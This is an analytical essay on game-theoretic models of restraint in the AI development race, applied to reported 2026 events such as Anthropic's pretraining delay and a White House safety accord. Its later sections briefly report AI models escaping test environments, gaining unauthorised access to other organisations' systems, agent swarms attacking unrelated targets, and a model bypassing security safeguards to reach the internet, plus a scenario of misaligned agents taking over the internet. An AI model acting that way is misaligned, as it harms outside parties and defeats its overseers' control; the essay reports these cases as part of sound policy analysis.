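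- If only those that hold back benefit, the limit on c rises to 0.30, by the same global-games reasoning as for a stag hunt that needs only some of the hunters.

Access to government contracts or shared safety research could be limited to developers that hold back, but a lower risk of catastrophe benefits everyone. And if one defector could cause the catastrophe alone, no rule can make its defection tolerable.

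Reducing noise is the least reliable way to increase restraint. In the logit equilibrium of Anderson and colleagues, with restraint running from 0 to 1, the density of choices at full restraint exceeds the density at none by (1/n − c)/μ. With five developers, cutting the noise parameter μ from 0.1 to 0.02 raises this difference from 1 to 5 when c = 0.1 but lowers it from −1 to −5 when c = 0.3. Less noise strengthens the existing tendency, so it favours restraint only if nc is below 1.

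Even then, for five developers with c between 1/7 and 1/5, reducing noise from a very high level at first lowers average restraint, and raises it only as noise falls further. When nc is above 1, however, keeping developers' choices noisy achieves little, because most of the extra restraint that noise produces is above the minimum and so wasted.

Better information about risk can change c as well as reduce noise. It lowers c if developers systematically underestimate the danger, because they then see more benefit in joint restraint, and raises c if they overestimate it.

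### Prisoner's dilemma or assurance game?

This analysis matters only if developers would hold back when they trusted one another to do the same. In both an assurance game and a prisoner's dilemma, a developer may lose out by slowing down alone, but only in a prisoner's dilemma would it keep racing even if all the others slowed down. Public debate often assumes a prisoner's dilemma, as in Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). The article says no single lab can slow down alone without losing out, which could be true in either game.

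*Against racing to AGI* (2025) rejects the prisoner's dilemma behind the usual case for racing, arguing that racing is not in a country's own interest. *The Manhattan Trap* (2025) argues that a race between states to build superintelligence is better described as a trust dilemma, also called an assurance game.

The answer may depend on how likely a catastrophe is. In *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, a post on the forum LessWrong, two players can build superintelligence or pause. Let p be the probability that the winner's system is misaligned and destroys everyone. Winning is worth W, losing −W, catastrophe −D, and a joint pause 0. A player who builds while the other pauses expects

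(1 − p)·W − p·D

If p is above W/(W + D), this is negative and the game is a stag hunt. If catastrophe is nine times as bad as winning is good, the threshold is 10%.

The post considers only two players, but its payoffs can be extended to n. A lone builder's expected payoff does not depend on n, so the threshold for a stag hunt remains 10%. The potential does depend on n. If nobody else builds, pausing is better than building by pD − (1 − p)W. If m others build, building is better by 2(1 − p)W/(m + 1), because it gives the developer a one in m + 1 chance of turning a loss into a win. The potential is higher when everyone pauses than when everyone builds if the first amount exceeds the sum of the second over all m from 1 to n − 1. With D = 9W, this requires p above 18% for two developers, 28% for five and 35% for ten. The number of developers matters less here than in the minimum-effort game,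 because a developer who joins many other builders has only a small chance of winning.

Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, find both kinds of game in a single model. Two firms choose how fast to advance and risk a shared disaster whenever the more capable firm is above a safety threshold. The threshold advances at a fraction g of the firms' top speed. A firm's profits grow at rate α with its own capability and shrink at rate β with its rival's. If the hazard is constant above the threshold, the outcome depends on two cutoffs.

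- Below (1 − g)(α − β), racing is an equilibrium, and the firms cannot sustain a safe pace.
- Between that value and (1 − g)α, racing and pacing are both equilibria.
- Above (1 − g)α, pacing is an equilibrium, but unconditional racing is not.

With α = 2, β = 1 and g = 1/2, the cutoffs are 0.5 and 1. The middle range resembles an assurance game because both firms prefer pacing but neither can bring it about just by slowing down.

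Secrecy makes pacing harder to sustain. If new capabilities stay hidden until deployment, a firm can build a lead before its rival responds. In the middle range, pacing can therefore be sustained only if the delay before the rival responds is short enough. With the same values in Fudenberg and Koh's formula, the longest delay that still sustains pacing is about seven times as long at a hazard of 0.9 as at 0.6.

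Most of these models have only two players. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) has a frontrunner and a laggard, who choose between racing and a moratorium. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) lists its two-player setting as a limitation, because the real race may also include private companies and smaller states.

### Models with more developers

Armstrong and colleagues published an early model with any number of teams in 2013. Each team has a random capability between 0 and K and chooses a safety level s from 0 to 1. The team with the highest capability minus safety wins, and then causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. A successful AI is worth 1 to the team that builds it and 1 − E to each of the others, so E measures the enmity between teams.

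Suppose teams do not know even their own capability. Cutting safety by a small amount raises a team's chance of winning by that amount divided by K, and winning instead of losing is worth s·E. But the team wins 1/n of the time anyway, and in those cases the cut makes a disaster more likely. The two effects balance at

s = K/(E·n)

or at full safety if this is above 1. With K and E both equal to 1, the risk of disaster is 50% for two teams and 80% for five. The 1/n resembles the one in the minimum-effort game, though here it is a team's chance of winning instead of its chance of being the lowest.

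Adding teams can raise or lower the danger in this model. If each team knows only its own capability, the less capable teams take the risks, and the winner is less likely to have low capability when there are more teams. At E = 1/2, going from two teams to five raises the risk from 56% to 72% when K is 1, but lowers it from 4.7% to 4.0% when K is 4.

Armstrong and colleagues also find that teams are safest when they know nothing about anyone's capability, whereas Fudenberg and Koh find that transparency helps. The results probably differ because Armstrong's teams choose once, so information only shows them how close the race is, while Fudenberg and Koh's firms keep adjusting and can respond when a rival speeds up.

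A more recent model, in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026), divides a fixed pool of industry resources among the firms. With more firms, more of the pool goes to speed and less to safety. Above a critical number, firms race to build artificial general intelligence (AGI) even though they expect a net loss from achieving it. A rival's catastrophe would harm them anyway, so they might as well try to win. But a firm that credibly commits to caution leads its rivals to slow down too, which can leave all of them better off (UChicago Harris, 2026).

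Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, adds competitors without dividing resources among them. Each lab chooses what share of its computing power to spend on research that advances its AI. Arriving early improves its chance of winning a commercial prize, but a catastrophe at any lab destroys the value of every lab. At a given research share, the total hazard is the same for any number of labs, so each of n labs causes only 1/n of the hazard and takes only that part into account.

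A racing lab therefore accepts another month of delay only if a month's delay by every lab would reduce the hazard by at least n times what the lab gains from arriving a month earlier, which is the a/b condition again. With three labs, the gain is 2.75% a month, so the required reduction is about 8.3%.

| Racing labs | Reduction in hazard needed to accept a month's delay | Share of computing power spent on research | Risk of catastrophe |
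|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 5.0% | 11% | 53% |
| 3 | 8.3% | 50% | 75% |
| 4 | 10.6% | 95% | 81% |

With five labs the risk is still 81%, because research is already at its upper limit. The levels in the table are illustrative, since Gan calibrated the model so that three labs would spend half their computing power on research and face a 75% risk. The increase with each extra lab also depends on how the hazard grows. If each lab carries a fixed hazard of its own, research shares can fall as labs join, though total risk still rises in every case Gan calculated, from one lab to five.

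Gan's race is closer to a prisoner's dilemma than to an assurance game. A common rule on research shares would cut the risk for three labs to 6%, but each lab would then gain by speeding up again. Restraint by a single lab still reduces risk because the labs' hazards add up. If one lab alone adopts the common rule's share, the others slow down partway and risk falls to 57%, a drop equal to 27% of the reduction under the common rule. In a strict minimum-effort game, one lab's restraint would achieve nothing unless the others followed.

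Whether rivals follow when one lab slows down depends on the number of labs. For small changes, rivals in a field of n labs follow only if the prize is worth more than n(n − 2) times what each lab keeps without winning. With two labs any prize is enough, but with five it has to be worth more than 15 times as much. Rivals are therefore less likely to reciprocate in a larger field, which qualifies Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues' more hopeful result about commitments.

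Gan's model also shows a drawback of treating restraint as a single quantity. If a rule raises the share of computing power that each of the three labs devotes to safety from 5% to 25%, the labs increase their research share from 50% to 75%. Risk then falls only to 54%, whereas it would fall to 4% if the labs also coordinated their research.

Experiments on races with several players are scarcer. *To regulate or not* (2019) extended an evolutionary model of safe and unsafe development to any number of teams. Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Are More Diverse*, used a similar payoff rule in a game played by AI language models. In a single round, a player earns more from unsafe development whatever the others do, and everyone earns more when all are unsafe than when all are safe. The only reason for caution is that unsafe choices put the winner's earnings at risk. In groups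 of three to five, unsafe play did not consistently rise or fall with group size, and the patterns differed between models. This is weak evidence about group size, partly because some models could recall the rules but not track the state of the race.

In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), people played the two-player version. They responded to their opponent's previous choice, and those who were behind were more likely to choose unsafe development.

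## How well AI developers fit the model

Under the minimum-effort model, AI developers are assumed to choose their levels of restraint at the same time, without talking, and to err independently. They are also assumed to have many rounds in which to learn what to expect, and to all prefer joint restraint to joint racing. The least restrained developer is assumed to set the outcome for everyone. Events in 2026 contradict most of these assumptions, though not always in ways that make restraint harder.

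### Which developer sets the outcome

In November 2026 Anthropic slowed down without waiting for its rivals to do the same. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had delayed its next model's pretraining, the long first stage of training, by at least six weeks. *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026) reports that the company wanted time to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights, the numbers a thief would need to copy it. Anthropic also moved more than 100 technical staff to safety projects.

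The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, modelled the effect. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, gives a median delay to dangerous capabilities of two to three days, which he thinks is slightly too low. He expects a larger effect from waiting periods, during which a company may not use a newly trained model to improve future ones. Anthropic is trying a 14-day wait, and Amodei suggests that a legal requirement should start at 60 to 90 days. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, used the AI Futures Project's model to estimate how long a waiting period would delay superintelligence.

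| Waiting period | Delay to full automation of AI research | Delay to automation of nearly all white-collar work | Delay to superintelligence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 days | 2 weeks | 4 weeks | 37 days |
| 60 days (60–90 in Lifland's estimates) | 2 months | 3.5–5 months | 126 days |

Six weeks without pretraining therefore postpone the danger by only about 6% of that time. Anthropic's other research continues during those weeks, so the company itself probably loses little time. The small effect therefore doesn't show that less careful rivals cancel Anthropic's restraint.

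A longer delay can require restraint from more developers, because the danger begins when the *first* developer reaches a dangerous level of capability, and developers start from different positions. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei as saying that US companies are rarely more than a few months apart, and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. Suppose that, with no restraint, three developers would reach the dangerous level in months 0, 3 and 9. The leader alone can postpone the danger to month 3, the first two together can postpone it to month 9, and any longer delay requires all three.

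The different starting positions also change the threshold at which restraint fails. Let c be a developer's loss from waiting a month, divided by its gain when the danger arrives a month later. The potential rises with the arrival date as long as c times the number of developers that have to wait is below 1. At c = 0.4, the potential is greatest when the two leaders wait until month 9 and the third developer does not wait. If all three started level, c times the number waiting would be 1.2, and the potential would be greatest with no restraint.

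The minimum-effort model is too pessimistic about short delays. *From Compute Overhang to Compute Crunch* describes OpenAI and Anthropic as the two companies setting the pace, so the relevant group might be only those two. The model is more accurate for long delays. Lifland thinks that making the risk very small would take many years, far longer than the US lead over China, and would therefore probably require international coordination.

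Followers' progress also depends partly on leaders. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *How to pace the US frontier*, argue that if US companies slowed down, Chinese companies would have weaker models to learn from and worse algorithms to steal. If a follower nine months behind lost half a month of progress for every month the leader waited, it would take 18 months to catch up.

A lagging developer's lapse does little harm while its systems are too weak to cause a catastrophe, but they may not stay that weak for long. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) worried in September that within 6 to 12 months a misaligned swarm of AI agents could take over the entire internet with a network of hijacked computers. A developer 6 to 12 months behind would reach that level a year or two after he wrote. The leaders might have better defences by then, since Amodei also expects AI to be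 among the best tools against carelessly built AI.

Security fits the weakest-link description better than timing does. A thief who wants a frontier model needs to break into only one company that has one, and can choose the worst guarded. Anthropic's extra security protects its own model but does not prevent theft from another company.

### Talking, and checking what rivals do

Unlike the subjects of the 1990 experiment, AI developers announce their intentions and respond to one another. In September 2026, Amodei committed Anthropic to giving outside evaluators access similar to an employee's. Within days, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said his company would do the same (Constantin, 2026, *Sam Altman backs Dario Amodei's call to slow down*).

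Moving in sequence can make high effort much more likely. With five players, two effort levels, c = 1/4 and μ = 0.2, all five choose high effort less than 0.1% of the time when they choose simultaneously. If they choose one after another and each sees the earlier choices, all five do so 86% of the time under the same logit rule. The last player takes no risk, because the others have already committed. This makes the last player more reliable, which reduces the risk for the fourth, and so on back to the first.

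This works only if players can see each choice and nobody can take it back. A company can end a training delay whenever it likes, and outsiders may not find out for months.

Promises are also less believable among AI developers than in the laboratory game. In the game, a player who plans to choose low effort earns the same whatever the others do, and so gains nothing by misleading them. But a developer that keeps racing gains ground when its rivals slow down, so it has a reason to promise restraint even if it does not intend to keep the promise.

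Amodei calls embedded evaluators the key step in making promises of restraint verifiable, and reported in November that Anthropic had begun working with them. Evaluators can reassure rivals only if they are free to report what they find in time for rivals to respond to a lapse.

A wider agreement followed on 29 September, when the heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta, xAI and the chipmaker NVIDIA, together with OpenAI's president, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, lists its four layers of control:

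- monitoring of models during training and deployment
- an internal team that checks the monitoring
- an independent outside auditor
- a committee of the board that oversees the rest.

The companies also agreed to meet regularly to set safety standards. The accord creates no legal requirements, but President Trump told reporters that it was morally binding.

None of the accord's four layers limits how fast the companies develop new models. No Chinese developers signed it, and a delay longer than the US lead would need at least some of them to take part.

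Developers also disagree about what counts as restraint. Players in the laboratory all chose from the same numbered scale, on which 7 was plainly more than 6, but AI companies have no common scale. Amodei favours waiting periods and blocking the training or release of models whose capabilities outrun their safeguards. Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, want to limit how far AI surpasses human intelligence, with safeguards in place before each step up (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*). Lifland prefers capping the computing power companies use for AI research. The Information's *OpenAI's 'Pacing 2.0' Problem* predicts that OpenAI will struggle to get all the leading developers to agree on a method.

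The law limits what AI developers can agree among themselves. Amodei says that some useful coordination is legally difficult and needs government support, and he has asked for a waiver from US antitrust law. On balance, communication still makes restraint easier than in the game without communication, especially between Anthropic and OpenAI, which have both promised to let outsiders check what they do. It helps less with developers that have made only general promises.

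### Shared mistakes

The model predicts the worst outcomes for large groups when each member errs independently. AI developers might err together for several reasons. If several companies rely on the same testing methods, a dangerous tendency that the tests miss could lead all of them to go ahead with models they should have held back. Companies that train on one another's outputs may also copy one another's flaws.

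Their recent failures have been similar too. Mascellino reports that Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI all disclosed incidents in which models reached beyond their test environments. Four of Anthropic's cases involved unauthorised access to other organisations' systems. Amodei was particularly concerned by the incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. In that incident, a swarm of agents attacked targets unrelated to their task. He wrote that every frontier company should act as if the incident had happened to them.

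These incidents are lapses in control over AI systems, which may not coincide with lapses in a company's decision to hold back. Still, they suggest that the errors have common causes. The table shows how much common causes could matter for ten developers that each lapse 5% of the time. In the table, a common cause makes all ten lapse at once, and the remaining lapses are independent.

| Share of each developer's lapses with a common cause | All ten hold back | At least eight hold back |
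|---|---|---|
| None | 60% | 99% |
| Half | 75% | 97% |
| All | 95% | 95% |

If one lapse is enough for a catastrophe, shared errors make joint restraint easier than the model implies, because each developer has less to fear from the others' separate mistakes. But an arrangement that tolerates two defectors works less well, because a common error removes the safety margin. Shared errors can also lead developers to coordinate on the wrong level of restraint. For example, they may all do too little because they trust the same faulty test.

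In Crawford's evolutionary argument, players imitate whoever earns most, so a single defection can pull the whole group down. This is different from players suffering the same accident. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, describes copying in the opposite direction. He says that when job candidates tell other companies they chose Anthropic for a particular safety practice, those companies become much more interested in it. He calls this a "race to the top" and concedes that it works best for the leading company, whose progress also speeds up the field.

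Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, objects that Anthropic's example leads others to copy both its safety practices and its race to superintelligence. Whether imitation increases restraint therefore depends on whether safety practices or racing brings a company more customers and recruits. Amodei offers his experience of recruiting as evidence for the effect of safety practices, but it does not measure the effect of racing.

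### Few rounds, new uncertainty

The large groups in the 1990 experiments needed about ten rounds to learn what to expect, and by then they had settled on low effort. It's not obvious what would count as a round for AI developers. A new model's release gives rivals only indirect evidence of how much care went into it. Decisions to delay training a new generation are more informative but much rarer. If each company faced such a decision every three months, it would have two to four in the 6 to 12 months that Amodei was worried about.

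A short game leaves less time for effort to drift down, but this helps little because most of the loss comes from differences among the players' first choices. In the earlier illustration of Crawford's formula, a group of five had an average minimum of 3.7 in the first round and 2.5 in the end, on the scale from 1 to 7. In the fourth round it would be 3.3.

The more serious problem is that uncertainty may not fade. Laboratory subjects played the same game in each round, whereas each generation of AI models changes what developers stand to gain or lose. If uncertainty persists, permanent noise is a more realistic assumption than lock-in. If players' efforts differed as much in every round as in the first, the average minimum in the group of five would be 2.4 in the fourth round and would reach the bottom of the scale by the eighth.

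Both problems make restraint harder than in a game with time to learn, but developers also learn in a way that laboratory subjects could not, because an incident at one company can change what all of them believe about the danger. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*, reports that OpenAI delayed training its most powerful models in September after one of them bypassed security safeguards to get onto the internet. The incident involving Hugging Face was one of Amodei's two reasons for proposing that the industry slow down. Such warnings raise the perceived benefit of joint restraint, which lowers c, but they help only if they come before an irreversible error.

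### Would developers hold back if the others did?

Many people at the leading companies describe their situation as an assurance game. In *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), 1,386 employees of frontier AI companies wrote that each company is under intense competitive pressure not to slow down alone. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for slowing down together. OpenAI responded that the world may need to pace AI development "at some point in the future" (quoted in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier*).

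Such statements cannot rule out a prisoner's dilemma, since a developer that planned to break an agreement would still gladly sign a letter supporting one. Employees who sign a letter also do not decide whether their companies keep an agreement.

Actions that require sacrifice are better evidence. Altman has accepted that focusing on safety involves trade-offs, according to Deccan Chronicle's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman Voices Support for ‘Pacing’ AI Development* (2026), and both OpenAI and Anthropic have delayed training. Anthropic held back alone, although it would have gained nothing from this in a strict minimum-effort game. It may have hoped that others would follow, or expected to benefit even if they didn't, for example through better security and easier recruitment. If some restraint benefits a developer whatever its rivals do, developers will show that much without coordinating. They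 would need to coordinate only on restraint beyond that level, so modest restraint would be easier than the model implies.

Short delays are weak evidence of whether developers would accept longer ones. In the laboratory game everyone prefers the highest common effort, but Amodei rejects a full stop or pause as "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because he thinks authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first. Altman and Brockman, in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, likewise call it imperative to keep building smarter AI. If one developer thinks that joint restraint above 4 on a seven-point scale does more harm than good, it will not go above 4 even when all the others choose 7, so the group minimum cannot exceed 4, however much the developers trust one another.

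Governments can lower this ceiling. In *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, Basu (2026) writes that the White House's terms for the companies are that they press ahead, project optimism and police themselves. Amodei mentions a new hotline between the United States and China for reporting AI incidents, so the two governments that matter most have at least begun to talk.

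The restraint developers currently favour may also fall short of what they say they need. Amodei thinks an extra year or two before critical capabilities could greatly reduce the risk. Gould and Bostock estimate that a 60-day waiting period would add about four months, so even full coordination on that rule would provide only a fraction of the time Amodei describes.

### Language models as players

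Experiments with language models test whether the theory's assumptions hold for a different kind of player. They are not direct evidence about AI developers, because people still decide whether to delay a model. In a broad comparison with human behaviour, *Rationality Check! Benchmarking the Rationality of Large Language Models* (2025) found that models in minimum-effort games tended to choose consistently efficient efforts and scored well above people. It suggests this is because the models vary less and keep to stable strategies.

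That is compatible with logit play at low noise if the players start at high effort and choose from discrete effort levels, because a group can then stay at a high common effort for a long time. The models may also have learned which answer looks cooperative from text about the game in their training data. Neither possibility implies that they would return to high effort after a low choice.

Language models seem to coordinate less well in larger groups. *Do LLMs Beat Nash?* (2026) tested copies of the same model that knew they were copies but could not communicate. Several models did better than the Nash benchmark in most kinds of two-player game. They coordinated far less reliably in team games, and most did worse than the benchmark when they had three actions to choose from. Copies of a model ought to make similar mistakes, but surprisingly this did not prevent the teams' poor results.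 However, the team games differed from the two-player games in more than the number of players, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of group size.

*Cooperative Profiles Predict Multi-Agent LLM Team Performance in AI for Science Workflows* (2026) uses a game much closer to the theory's. Ten agents choose efforts from 0 to 10, and each receives twice the group minimum minus its own effort. Here c = 1/2 and nc = 5, so the logit equilibrium with little noise is near 0. In one version, the agents can discuss strategy first. The instructions warn them that a single low choice hurts everyone who chose high, which could make them more cautious than the students in the 1990 study. Because the group size is fixed at ten, the experiment cannot show how size affects effort, but anyone could repeat it cheaply with two, five or twenty agents.

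Language models may also not learn in the way Crawford's account requires. Maini, Goldstone and Tiganj (2026), in *High Volatility and Action Bias Distinguish LLMs from Humans in Group Coordination*, had groups choose numbers that had to add up to an unknown target, with feedback only on the group's result. People adapted and their choices stabilized over successive games, while the models switched too much and often failed to improve. If the models played a minimum-effort game in the same way, their uncertainty would persist and lower the group minimum in every round.

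Diffusion of responsibility can also make a team of people or AI agents less careful, even without noise. Each member does less when the others seem reliable, because somebody else will probably catch the problem. This is almost the reverse of the minimum-effort game, where reliable partners make high effort more worthwhile. If AI developers behave like this, trust could reduce restraint. For example, a company might test its own models less thoroughly once outside evaluators were on site. Restraint would then be harder than the model implies, and developers would need to agree on who is responsible for each check as well as reassure one another.
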